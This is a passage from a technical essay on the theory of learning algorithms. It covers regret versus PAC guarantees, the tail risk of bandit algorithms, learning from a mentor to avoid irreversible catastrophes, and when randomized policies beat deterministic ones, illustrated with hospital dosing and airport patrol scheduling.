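where d is the difference in success rate between the best treatment and the next best, and D is a constant that does not depend on n. The words "at least one way" are necessary because an algorithm that always recommends treatment 1 will be right whenever treatment 1 happens to be the best.

The slower f grows, the higher this lower bound is. An even split's regret grows in proportion to n, so its bound shrinks exponentially, and Bubeck and colleagues show that its simple regret does too. If f(n) is ln n, the bound becomes ½ d × n^(−D), which shrinks much more slowly. When shrinkage is exponential, each additional batch of patients of a certain size halves the expected gap, whereas with n^(−D) and D equal to 1, the hospital has to double the total number of patients to halve the bound.

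The proof relies on bad luck that a low-regret algorithm does not correct. Suppose the best of three treatments works for 60% of patients but fails for the first 10 who receive it. The probability of this is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. The algorithm now has the same evidence about this treatment as it would about a useless one, so it seldom tries the treatment again. If the worst treatment has also failed every time, the algorithm cannot distinguish the best from the worst. It will then normally recommend the middle treatment, and if it recommends one of the other two, it may well pick the worst. If 1,000 patients were instead split evenly among the treatments, about 333 would receive the best one, and the chance of it failing for all of them would be less than 1 in 10¹³⁰.

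The theorem describes behavior as n becomes large. For small or moderate n, Bubeck and colleagues find that algorithms designed for low cumulative regret can give better recommendations than an even split. Low regret also implies at least a reasonable final policy, since a regret bound can be converted into a PAC bound by a standard method.

*Proportional Response* (Krishnamurthy, Athey and colleagues, 2023) finds a related trade-off in *contextual bandits*, where the algorithm sees each patient's characteristics before it chooses a treatment. On problems where every type of patient has a clearly best treatment, an algorithm can achieve lower simple regret than the best possible worst-case guarantee. But if it lowers simple regret to 1/√ω of that guarantee, its cumulative regret on some of these problems must be about √ω times the corresponding worst-case guarantee. With ω = 4, the hospital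 would get half the simple regret but twice the cumulative regret. The paper's algorithm lets the user choose ω, up to the number of treatments, and comes close to the best possible trade-off when there are enough patients.

The trade-off gets worse if the goal changes after the trial. Xu and colleagues give the example of a health app that first maximizes healthy behaviour. The researchers then decide that too few users are responding to the messages, so they change the reward and use the trial data to produce a fixed policy for the new goal. A low-regret algorithm will have avoided actions that were poor under the old reward, and one of these may be the best under the new reward. In the worst case,

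simple regret × √(cumulative regret) ≥ a positive constant

In a trial with T decisions, standard algorithms have a cumulative regret of order √T, which forces a simple regret of order T^(−1/4). Choosing actions purely at random would reduce the simple regret to order T^(−1/2). For T = 10,000, ignoring constants, the simple regret is 0.1 with standard algorithms and 0.01 with random choice.

Xu and colleagues then minimize the same sum as in the example with two doses, cumulative regret plus m times simple regret, where m is the number of later decisions. For a trial of 10,000 decisions followed by 10,000 more, the optimum under their formula is to make about 5% of the trial decisions at random and leave the rest to a low-regret algorithm. If a million decisions will follow, the optimum is to make every trial decision at random. Both figures again leave out constants. So when a trial is short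 and many people will use its result, anyone who consistently cares about total welfare has reason to prefer a design with very high regret during the trial.

### Letting volunteers do the exploring

If patients differ in how much risk they will accept, a hospital can treat them under different policies. In *Tiered Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) imagine one group of paid volunteers, or patients keen to try something new, and another group who want a well-tested treatment. The program maintains a policy for each group, and both policies use data from the first group.

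The program gives volunteers the treatment with the highest optimistic estimate and cautious patients the one with the highest pessimistic estimate. Suppose an established dose gives 28 periods in range, with a margin of error of 1, and a new dose gives 29, with a margin of 4. Adding the margins gives optimistic estimates of 29 and 33, so the volunteers get the new dose. Subtracting them gives pessimistic estimates of 27 and 25, so the cautious patients get the established one. The margins shrink as the volunteers' data accumulate, and the cautious patients switch only if the new dose's pessimistic estimate becomes the higher of the two.

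Huang and colleagues prove that the cautious group's expected regret can stay below a constant, however many patients the hospital treats. The regret of an ordinary learner that treats everyone alike must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of patients. The volunteers' regret stays close to the best achievable, so they need not fare much worse than they would under an ordinary learner.

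This result requires the best action to be better than the others by some minimum amount. If the difference can be arbitrarily small, separating the groups brings no improvement in the worst case. Huang and colleagues also assume that both groups respond to treatment in the same way. That assumption is doubtful in medicine, where people who volunteer for a new drug may be younger, healthier or more desperate than those who do not.

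Exploration is easier to defend when its subjects are informed volunteers, but not every version of the scheme uses them. In one example from Huang and colleagues, an online platform explores on users of its free service and gives paying customers the safer policy. The equivalent in health care would expose people to more risk because they have less money.

### Rare disasters

Total performance can look good on average while hiding a small chance of a very bad run. Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that algorithms with the lowest possible growth in expected regret necessarily carry this risk. Thompson sampling, in its basic form, is one of them. For most common types of reward, the probability of a large regret is roughly

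Pr( R(T) > x ) ≈ 1/x

where T is the number of patients and x can be anything from a small power of T up to a fixed fraction of T. The approximation leaves out constants and other factors that matter little when T is large. At the top of the range, regret is *linear*, meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of patients, as it would if the algorithm kept using an inferior treatment. The probability of this is of order 1/T.

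For a trial with 10,000 patients, that probability is about 1 in 10,000. Suppose the best treatment cures everybody and the inferior one cures half. If the inferior one were used throughout, 5,000 fewer patients would be cured. Yet this disaster adds only 5,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.5 to the expected regret, which is of the order of ln 10,000, or about 9. Someone who looks only at expected regret therefore has little reason to prevent it. But if a thousand hospitals each ran such a trial, the chance of a disaster in at least one of them would be about 10%.

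The most likely cause is that the best treatment happens to do badly for the first few patients, and the algorithm then uses it so rarely that it takes a very long time to correct the mistake. Bubeck and colleagues use the same kind of bad luck in their proof.

This result does not by itself support PAC guarantees. A guarantee with δ = 0.05 allows failure in 1 run out of 20, which is 500 times as often as 1 in 10,000. Many of those failures may be slight, with a gap just above ε, but the guarantee does not limit their size.

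Wrong assumptions make the problem worse. Fan and Glynn study an algorithm designed for a particular amount of random variation in the rewards. If the best treatment's results vary more than that, expected regret can grow almost in proportion to T. The same can happen when successive rewards are correlated, as they might be if patients come in during an outbreak.

In Fan and Glynn's analysis, doubling the amount of exploration reduces the probability of linear regret from about 1/T to about 1/T². *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) derives the best possible trade-off between expected regret and the probability of a large regret. An algorithm that keeps expected regret near ln T on every problem must run a substantial risk of large regret. If its expected regret is allowed to grow like √T, which is still the best achievable rate in the worst case,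 that risk can be made to fall exponentially. The table gives rough figures for T = 10,000, again without constants.

| Design | Expected regret on a typical problem | Probability of linear regret |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected regret | ln T, about 9 | 1/T, or 1 in 10,000 |
| Twice as much exploration | 2 ln T, about 18 | 1/T², or 1 in 100 million |
| Expected regret allowed to grow like √T | 100 | e^(−√T), about 4 in 10⁴⁴ |

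Even in the last row, the average loss is only 0.01 per patient, so most hospitals should find this a good trade. They can make it and still judge a learner by regret, as long as they look at more than regret's expected value.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues also find that it helps to know T, the number of patients, in advance. Under the last design, the probability of a regret above 1,000 is about e^(−100) if the designers know there will be 10,000 patients, and about e^(−32) if they do not. Both probabilities are tiny, but the difference counts against a learner meant to run indefinitely, the kind of learner that the argument from changing conditions supports.

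### Mistakes with no recovery

Even a strict limit on the probability of large regret depends on the learner being able to recover from mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all regret bounds rely on this assumption. Some require that no action has permanent effects, and others require that the environment resets at the start of each episode. The learner can then try everything and keep what works, but Plaut and colleagues do not want surgical robots or autonomous weapons to learn that way.

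The simplified hospital meets the reset assumption because the program starts afresh with each new patient. But a patient's death is permanent, and it adds at most 35 lost periods in range to the regret. The designers could penalize death much more heavily, but a program that learns purely by trial and error would still have to give a lethal dose to learn that it was lethal. There may be no reset for a single robot or a weapon that could start a war.

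Plaut and colleagues replace the sum of rewards with a product. The reward at each step is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, so the product over all steps is the probability of never having one. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe at each step is 1/√T. The average risk per step goes to zero as T grows, which is success by the standard of an ordinary regret bound. But with T = 10,000, the agent avoids catastrophe with probability 0.99 at each step, so its chance of avoiding it at every step is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

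Since trial and error is too dangerous here, the agent may ask a mentor what to do in the current state. Regret is now the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout, minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of steps in which the agent asks for help to go to zero as the number of steps T grows. They assume that the mentor's action in one state is nearly as safe in a very similar state, so the agent can reuse advice and ask only in unfamiliar situations.

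Without further assumptions, an agent that asks a mentor for help in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even where the mentor would certainly have avoided one. This is because the mentor's policy may be too complicated to infer from a limited number of answers.

Plaut and colleagues then suppose that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. For such classes, they give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking for help both go to zero, so being able to ask for help makes up for being unable to recover from mistakes. Under different assumptions, a second algorithm gives the same guarantees for a class known to be hard for ordinary online learners, in which the mentor switches from one action to another once the state passes some threshold. In a hospital, the mentor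 would be a physician, and the guarantee would be that the program eventually becomes almost as safe as that physician, but not that it becomes safer.

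## The case for randomized policies

A program may have good reason to randomize even after it has finished learning, so the case for randomizing is separate from the case for continual learning or low regret. A hospital can adopt a fixed stochastic policy or mixture, and a mixture can have its own high-confidence certificate. The theorem that some deterministic policy is always optimal assumes a known model, a single quantity to maximize, and an environment that does not react to the policy. Randomizing can help when any of these assumptions fails.

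### Limits on averages

Suppose a hospital has two drugs for the same condition. The mild drug has a benefit of 1 and a toxicity of 0, and the strong drug has a benefit of 3 and a toxicity of 1. Average toxicity must not exceed 0.3. This is a constrained MDP with one state and one decision per patient.

Under a deterministic policy, everybody gets the same drug. The strong drug would break the limit, so everybody gets the mild one, and the average benefit is 1. If the hospital instead gives each patient the strong drug with probability p, then

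average benefit = 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

average toxicity = p

The limit allows p = 0.3, which raises the average benefit to 1.6.

A critic will point out that 0.3 is an average toxicity, which no patient experiences. Out of 1,000 patients, about 300 get the strong drug and a toxicity of 1. The other 700 get a benefit of 1, the same as under the deterministic policy. If the limit exists because a toxicity above 0.3 is dangerous for a person, the randomized policy meets the limit on average but endangers about 300 people.

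The randomized policy is easier to defend if the limit applies to a resource that patients share. Suppose the strong treatment requires an intensive-care bed, and the hospital has 30 beds for every 100 patients. The hospital then needs to limit the total number of beds used, and the randomized policy is a lottery for those beds among equally needy patients.

Whether randomizing helps depends on the kind of limit the designers intend. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) distinguishes limits on an expected cost from limits that must hold with a set probability, in every state, or with certainty. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) explains why randomizing doesn't help when a limit must hold at every step of every possible run. If a policy mixes a risky action with a safe one, some runs will include the risky action, however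 small its probability, and violate the limit one step later. When the limit applies to an average, however, a mix of two actions can be strictly better than either.

A limit on the probability of a disaster can also be a limit on an average. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, discuss a chemical plant that might explode. They think it inappropriate to subtract lost lives from the plant's output, so they cap the probability of an explosion separately. They score a run 1 if it ends in a disaster and 0 otherwise, so the expected score equals the probability of a disaster. Suppose the cap is 1%, a cautious policy has no risk, and a more productive one has a 3% risk. Using the productive policy in a randomly chosen third of runs meets the cap exactly, although workers at the plant during those runs face a 3% risk. Geibel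 and Wysotzki, however, look for good deterministic policies.

Constraints on long-run averages require very little randomization, even in large problems. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K such constraints, it is never necessary to randomize in more than K states. With one constraint, a hospital whose program distinguishes 10,000 states needs to randomize in at most one of them.

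On a graph of average benefit against average toxicity, each deterministic policy is a point. Mixing two policies gives the points on the line between them, so the achievable averages form a polygon with deterministic policies at its corners. The best policy within the toxicity limit is either at a corner or where the limit cuts an edge, and any point on an edge is a mixture of the two policies at its ends. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, show that with K constraints a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies is optimal, and that these policies can form a sequence in which each differs from the next in only one state. With one constraint, the hospital therefore needs at most two protocols that differ in only one state, and only patients who reach that state are affected by the random choice.

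The hospital can draw at each decision or once per patient and get the same averages, but it may have to adjust the probabilities. Suppose patients take a drug every day until they recover. The strong drug gives a ½ chance of recovery each day and the mild one a ¼ chance, so recovery takes 2 days on average with the strong drug and 4 with the mild one. If the hospital flips a fair coin every day, the daily chance of recovery is 3/8, and recovery takes 8/3 days on average, with 4/3 days on each drug. To get the same averages from one draw on admission, the hospital must choose the strong drug with probability ⅔:

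strong drug: ⅔ × 2 = 4/3 days

mild drug: ⅓ × 4 = 4/3 days

Denardo and colleagues give the general formula for this conversion. A single draw for the whole hospital works much less well because, in the original two-drug example, it would create a 30% chance that every patient experiences a toxicity of 1.

The hospital can also meet the limit without randomizing. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies* proves that, with one constraint, a policy that rotates between options in a fixed order is optimal in the long run. For example, the hospital could give the strong drug to the third, sixth and tenth of every ten patients. The average benefit is again 1.6, but each patient's treatment now depends on their place in the queue, which is hardly a better explanation to give them than a coin flip.

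Detailed measurements can also make randomization unnecessary. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) studies problems in which no exact state has a positive probability, as when the state includes a measurement on a continuous scale. It proves that in these problems, every randomized policy has a deterministic counterpart with the same expected reward and costs. *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) proves the same result for a wider range of state spaces.

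One crude policy of this kind gives the strong drug to patients whose blood test reading ends in 0, 1 or 2. About 30% of patients get the drug, and patients with identical readings are always treated the same way. But the last digit is effectively random, so someone who objects to arbitrary treatment should object to this rule too. A clinically meaningful rule, such as reserving the strong drug for the patients it helps most, would be easier to justify and could achieve more than 1.6.

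Fairness between groups can also require a limit on averages. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) analyses lending decisions with a German credit dataset. One of its measures of unfairness is the difference between social groups in applicants' average benefit from the lender's decisions. On this measure, stochastic policies were less unfair than deterministic cut-offs for the same benefit to the lender. Fairness therefore does not settle whether to randomize, because a stochastic policy can make groups more equal and still give different answers to two applicants with the same score, which critics of randomizing call unfair.

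### Guaranteed improvement under an uncertain model

In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh consider a manager who already has a working policy, the baseline, and wants a better one. The manager has a model of how the system behaves, with known margins of error, so several versions of the model fit the data. For each candidate policy π, they compare π with the baseline under every version m and take the worst result:

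guaranteed improvement of π = minimum over m of [ V(π, m) − V(baseline, m) ]

Their example has two possible models, and only a randomized policy improves on the baseline under both.

| Policy | Value under model 1 | Value under model 2 | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Always action 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Always action 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each action with probability ½ | 2.5 | 1.5 | ½ |

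If the policy takes action 1 with probability p, it improves on the baseline by p under model 1 and by 1 − p under model 2. The smaller of these is largest when p is ½, which guarantees an improvement of ½. A deterministic policy, with p equal to 0 or 1, guarantees an improvement of 0. Petrik and colleagues prove that the best guarantee may require a randomized policy, and that no constant factor limits how much a manager can lose by considering only deterministic ones. The example is enough to prove both parts, since no multiple of 0 reaches ½.

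A cautious hospital might still choose a deterministic policy. In the table, action 2 has a value of 2 under both models, while the coin flip's value is only 1.5 under model 2. Action 2 is therefore better for a hospital that wants the highest guaranteed value, although a manager who has to show an improvement whichever model is true would do better with the coin flip.

Petrik and colleagues contrast their approach with the usual safety test, which requires the new policy's worst value to be at least as high as the baseline's best value. Action 2 just passes, because both values are 2, but the coin flip fails. Even the baseline fails against itself, because its worst value is 1. The test is this strict because it can evaluate the new policy under one model and the baseline under another, although only one model can be true.

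Finding the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that treats the baseline's effects as known exactly. They consider this reasonable because the data often come from running the baseline.

The theorem concerns expected values, so a single draw for all patients satisfies it. But the hospital needs a new draw for each patient for its actual average improvement to approach ½ as it treats more patients. Drawing at every step has no further benefit, because the policy needs to randomize only one decision in this example. Giving the two treatments to alternate patients would also produce an average improvement of ½, provided the order of arrival is unrelated to how patients respond. As with limits on averages, the benefit comes from dividing patients between treatments,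 and randomizing is one convenient way to do that.

### Opponents who observe

Fixed rotations no longer work against an intelligent opponent. Suppose a commander has one patrol to guard two depots. A successful attack does 6 units of damage at depot A and 4 at depot B, and an attack on a guarded depot fails. The attacker watches long enough to learn the commander's policy, then attacks the depot where it will do the most damage.

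| Commander's policy | Expected loss if A is the target | Expected loss if B is the target | Loss against an observant attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Always guard B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Guard each with probability ½ | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Guard A with probability 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

A predictable commander always loses the unguarded depot. Alternating between the depots is as bad as always guarding B, because the attacker can wait for a night when A is unguarded. If the commander guards A with probability p, the expected loss is 6(1 − p) from an attack on A and 4p from an attack on B. The best p makes these equal:

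6(1 − p) = 4p, so p = 0.6

The attacker may know the probability that the patrol will be at a given place, but cannot know where it will be tonight. Some attacks will succeed, and the commander can only reduce the average damage.

Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg game*. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other observes it and responds. The leader can commit to a *mixed strategy*, which assigns a probability to each action. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) gives a small example in which the leader gets a reward of 2 without commitment, 3 by committing to one particular action, and an average of 3.5 by committing to a coin flip between two actions. Here the leader benefits from being observed, because the commitment changes what the other player does.

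Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a scheduling program, in August 2007 to place vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and in November to schedule patrols with dogs inside the terminals. According to Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008), James Butts, a senior official in the airport's police operations, said that terrorists may watch a target for 18 to 36 months. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that before ARMOR, the police used one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day, and moved it in a fixed, repeating sequence. An observer could easily learn the sequence and predict where the checkpoint would be on any date.

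ARMOR treats each time slot as a Stackelberg game. Its inputs include the damage an attack by each road could do and the chance of catching an attacker there, which falls as traffic gets heavier. They also include several types of attacker, from amateurs to well-financed groups, each with its own aims and an estimated probability. The program computes the best mixed strategy against this range of attackers, then draws a schedule from it. In one of Pita and colleagues' illustrations, the police have two checkpoints for three roads, A, B and C, and C matters much less than the others. The program might choose A and B with probability 70%, and each of the other two pairs with probability 15%. Officers can override the result, for instance if they have intelligence about a particular road. The program warns them if an override departs too far from the computed probabilities, since frequent overrides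 could make the schedule predictable again.

These weights make a large difference in the model. Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR with a schedule that gives every option the same probability. For Friday patrols, ARMOR's schedule scored 1.37 with three dog teams, while the equal-probability schedule scored −1.47 with six. But both scores are reliable only if the model describes attackers correctly.

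Evidence about real attackers is much weaker. Taylor and colleagues report that police found firearms in seven stops in January 2009, including more than twenty guns in one stop. Police might have found them under the old schedule too, and Pita and colleagues acknowledge that the arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints did not come from a controlled experiment. Taylor and colleagues add that nobody can count the attacks a security system deters. They do report laboratory experiments in which people earned money by attacking simulated targets. ARMOR's schedules did better than equal probabilities in every condition, whether the players could see the defender's strategy perfectly or not at all.

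Instead of randomizing, the police could use a fixed schedule and keep it secret. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) examines a similar idea for automated decisions such as loan approvals, where applicants may alter their details to get a better result. A secret deterministic rule can do better than a randomized one when each applicant acts alone. It loses this advantage once applicants pool a small number of observations, because each decision reveals part of the rule. The randomized rule keeps its advantage even when applicants know all the probabilities, since the system makes a new draw for each decision. Similarly, Taylor and colleagues note that knowing about ARMOR doesn't make it less effective, and that publicity may even help deter attacks.

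Another objection is that some attackers never watch the defender. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) points out that the usual argument for commitment depends on the attacker observing the defender over time before acting. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) largely answers this objection for the airport. In a class of games that includes ARMOR's, the best strategy against an observant attacker is also an equilibrium strategy against one who cannot observe, so the police do not need to know which kind they face.

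How often the defender must draw a new schedule depends on how quickly the attacker can observe and react. A single draw is useless once the attacker has watched long enough to predict the schedule. A new draw for each mission is enough if the attacker has to choose a target in advance. If the attacker can watch a patrol set out and act before it returns, the defender needs to draw again during the mission. ARMOR's schedules move checkpoints during the day for this kind of reason.

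All this is a strong reason to doubt that defence needs deterministic policies. The claim depends on the assumption that researchers can measure a policy's value in advance and then rely on it. But when an opponent adapts, the value of a deterministic policy depends on whether the opponent has worked it out. For example, "always guard A" might look perfect in a year of records in which every attacker chose A, then fail completely once attackers switch to B. A high-confidence guarantee based on those records would not cover the switch.

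However, the argument does not apply to military tasks without an adaptive opponent, such as aircraft maintenance, or to rules about whom soldiers may target, where predictability protects civilians. It is also compatible with requiring one fixed policy. "Guard A with probability 0.6" is a fixed policy that a commander can write down, check and use unchanged, and it guarantees an expected loss of at most 2.4 whatever the attacker does.

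### Learning what treatments cause

A hospital that chooses treatments deterministically may be unable to find out later whether it chose well. If every patient gets the mild drug, the hospital's records contain nothing about the strong one. The Vietnam War scoring system that Jia and colleagues studied had this problem, so they had to extrapolate.

Variation in treatment is not enough to compare two drugs if it reflects the doctors' judgement. Suppose doctors give the strong drug to patients who look especially ill. Those patients may do worse than the others even if the drug helps them, and the records may not include what the doctors noticed. If the hospital instead assigns drugs at random with known probabilities, the two groups of patients differ only by chance and by the drug they received.

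Random assignment also lets the hospital estimate the value of policies it has never used. Suppose the hospital has treated n patients and wants to evaluate a new deterministic policy. It keeps the patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy, and it gives each of them a weight of 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they received:

estimated value = (1/n) × sum over matching patients of (result ÷ probability of the treatment received)

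Return to the two drugs, and suppose the hospital has given the strong one to 1,000 patients with probability 0.3. It now considers a new rule: the strong drug for the 300 patients over 65, and the mild drug for the other 700. About 90 of the older patients have already had the strong drug, and each stands in for 1/0.3 patients, which makes 300. About 490 of the younger patients have had the mild drug, and each stands in for 1/0.7 patients, which makes 700. If the strong drug's average benefit was 4 in those older patients and the mild drug's was 1 in the younger ones, then

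estimated value = (300 × 4 + 700 × 1) / 1,000 = 1.9

The new rule has the same average toxicity as the original coin flip, 0.3, but a higher average benefit, 1.9 instead of 1.6. It is also deterministic, so the hospital can stop randomizing now that it has used randomization to gather the evidence for this rule.

Similarly, a bank that rejects everyone below a certain score never learns which of them would have repaid. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work on the need for randomization when the decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome.

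This argument requires a random draw for each patient or at each decision, depending on what the hospital wants to know. To compare two complete protocols, it should draw once per patient. If it flipped a fair coin between two doses at each of the 35 decisions in a stay, the chance that a patient's doses all matched a given protocol would be 1 in 2³⁵, or about 1 in 34 billion. To learn the immediate effect of a single dose or message, it should draw at each decision, as HeartSteps and Oralytics did, because each patient then provides many comparisons. One draw for the whole hospital allows comparison only with earlier patients or other hospitals.

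Alternating treatments in a clinical trial is risky even without an adversary. If staff can predict that the next patient will get the strong drug, they may hold back someone who looks frail. The treatment groups are then no longer comparable.

The need for random assignment shrinks as evidence accumulates, but it may not disappear. Lebichot, Guex and colleagues (2018), in *A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration*, list continual exploration in a changing environment among the reasons to randomize. The hospital could adopt the age rule for 95% of patients and keep the coin flip for the other 5%, chosen at random. This would lower the average benefit by only 0.05 × (1.9 − 1.6) = 0.015. But of every 1,000 patients, only about 10 would be younger people assigned the strong drug by coin flip, so the hospital might take years to notice if the drug started to work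 better for them.

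## What PAC and regret bounds imply about each other

A hospital with a proof of low regret may also want to know how many patients will be treated badly, or how good the final policy will be. Some proofs of one guarantee carry over to another with little loss. In other cases, no algorithm can satisfy two guarantees at once. The literature can look contradictory on this, mostly because "PAC" refers to both the mistake-count guarantee and the output guarantee.

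### One sequence of gaps

Dann and colleagues compare the guarantees using the sequence of optimality gaps Δ₁, Δ₂, Δ₃, …, one for each patient. Regret is the sum of the gaps, and a mistake-count PAC guarantee limits how many of them exceed ε.

Suppose three patients have gaps of 3, 1 and 2, so the regret is 6. Counting gives the same total. All three gaps exceed any level between 0 and 1, two exceed any level between 1 and 2, and one exceeds any level between 2 and 3, and 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. In general, if N(ε, T) is the number of gaps above ε among the first T patients, then

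R(T) = ∫ N(ε, T) dε

where the integral runs from 0 to the largest possible gap. Anyone who knows the count at every tolerance can therefore work out the regret. A count at one tolerance gives only rough limits:

ε × N(ε, T) ≤ R(T) ≤ ε × (T − N(ε, T)) + G × N(ε, T)

Here G is the largest possible gap. The lower limit holds because every mistake adds more than ε to the regret. The upper limit holds because a mistake adds at most G and any other episode adds at most ε. For example, if 150 of 200 patients have a gap above 1 and no gap exceeds 6, the regret is between 150 and 950.

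### Why no learner can have both forever

A mistake-count guarantee has to hold over an unlimited run, whereas a regret bound may keep rising as more patients arrive. Dann and colleagues prove that this difference makes two attractive guarantees incompatible. No algorithm can have both of the following on every bandit problem with two treatments:

- expected regret that grows more slowly than the number of patients, however long the run
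- a finite mistake-count bound for small ε

The proof compares two problems that are hard to tell apart. Suppose dose 1 works for 55% of patients in both hospital A and hospital B, while dose 2 works for 50% of patients in A and 60% in B. In A, giving dose 2 is a mistake with a gap of 0.05. If ε is below 0.05, the guarantee requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm gives dose 2 to at most a fixed number N of patients in A. After that, it gives everybody dose 1.

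However, the results of N patients cannot completely rule out that the hospital is B. Dose 2 fails with probability 0.5 in A and 0.4 in B, so each failure is 0.8 times as likely in B as in A. Each success is more likely in B. Any record with at most N uses of dose 2 is therefore at least 0.8^N times as likely in B as in A, which gives

Pr(at most N uses of dose 2 in B) ≥ 0.8^N × (1 − δ)

When this happens in B, the algorithm settles on the worse dose and loses 0.05 per patient from then on. Its expected regret in B therefore grows in proportion to the number of patients. The algorithm can avoid this only if it keeps returning to dose 2 forever, which means making infinitely many mistakes in hospital A.

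The conflict matters less in practice than one might expect from the theorem. If N is 20 and δ is 0.05, the probability of settling on the wrong dose in B is at least 1.1%, but an algorithm would need far more than 20 patients to detect a difference of 5 percentage points. With N = 1,000, that lower bound falls to about 1 in 10⁹⁷. The theorem also doesn't rule out having both guarantees in a trial with a known number of patients, because the number of mistakes is then finite.

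### What each bound leaves open

An algorithm can meet a mistake-count guarantee at one tolerance and still have very high regret. Suppose ε is 1 period in range, and an algorithm stops learning once it has a policy with a gap of 0.9. It will never make another mistake by this standard, but after a million patients its regret will be about 900,000 periods. Dann and colleagues point out that many PAC algorithms do stop learning once they find an ε-optimal policy.

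Designers who know the number of patients can reduce the regret by choosing ε to suit. Suppose the largest gap is 1 and the algorithm makes at most 1/ε² mistakes, the usual rate if constants are ignored. The upper limit then gives

R(T) ≤ εT + 1/ε²

A small ε makes the first term small and the second large. With ε = T^(−1/3), both terms equal T^(2/3). For a million patients, ε is 0.01 and the two terms add up to a bound of 20,000. The best regret bounds are of order √T, or 1,000.

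Dann and colleagues prove that a PAC bound of this form cannot guarantee regret below order T^(2/3), because some algorithms satisfy the bound and have regret that high. *√n-Regret for Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Function Approximation* (2019) finds the same limit for methods that use a PAC algorithm as a black box. An algorithm must keep improving the policies it explores with to reach regret of order √n, where n is the number of episodes.

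A regret bound allows infinitely many mistakes. Suppose regret after T patients can be at most √T. An algorithm could use a policy with a gap of 10 for patients 100, 400, 900, 1,600 and so on, at ever longer intervals, and the best policy for everybody else. After 1,600 patients it has made four such mistakes, so its regret is 40, which is exactly √1,600.

Standard low-regret algorithms behave a little like this. UCBVI, for instance, adds a margin of error to each action's estimated value and takes the action with the highest total. The margin is roughly √(ln T / n), where n is the number of times it has tried the action in that state. If it stops using a dose, n stays the same while ln T keeps rising, so the margin slowly widens until that dose has the highest total and UCBVI tries it again.

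### From low regret to one policy

Researchers nevertheless routinely convert regret bounds into PAC bounds. The tutorial *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the translation as easy. This does not contradict the theorems of Dann and colleagues, because the conversion produces an output PAC guarantee, which is a guarantee of one good policy after a finite number of patients. It does not limit mistakes in a run that continues.

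Chen and colleagues derive the conversion in a few lines. Suppose an algorithm's expected regret after K patients is at most C√K, where C depends on the size of the problem. The hospital picks one of the K policies at random, each with probability 1/K. The expected gap of this policy is the average gap over the run:

E(gap) = E(R(K)) / K ≤ C√K / K = C / √K

*Markov's inequality* then turns the average into a probability. If a quantity is never negative and has an average of 1, it can reach 10 in at most a tenth of cases, since more would push the average above 1. In the same way,

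Pr(gap > ε) ≤ C / (ε√K)

The right-hand side is at most δ once

K ≥ C² / (ε²δ²)

In the example with mistakes at patients 100, 400, 900 and so on, a policy drawn at random from the first million is bad with probability 1 in 10,000. Choosing the last one would be worse, because the policy used for patient 1,000,000 is one of the bad ones.

The weakness of the conversion is the δ² in the denominator. With C = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, it requires 1,000,000 patients. Algorithms built for the output guarantee need a number of patients that grows like ln(1/δ)/ε², which is about 460 here if constants are ignored. Making δ ten times smaller multiplies the first number by 100 but adds only about 230 to the second.

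Published rates often omit the dependence on δ. Chen and colleagues set δ to 1/ln(SAH), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of decisions per episode. Their notation leaves out logarithmic factors, so the dependence on δ no longer appears in the rate. For a hospital with 10,000 states, 5 doses and 35 decisions per stay, this δ is about 0.07, so the hospital could end up with a poor policy 1 time in 14. That may be good enough for comparing algorithms, but it's a weak assurance for patients.

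### The mixture and its members

A high-probability regret bound removes the problem only if the hospital keeps all K policies as a mixture. The mixture's value is the average of the K policies' values, so its gap is exactly R(K)/K. If R(K) is below the regret bound with probability at least 1 − δ, the mixture's gap is below that bound divided by K with the same probability.

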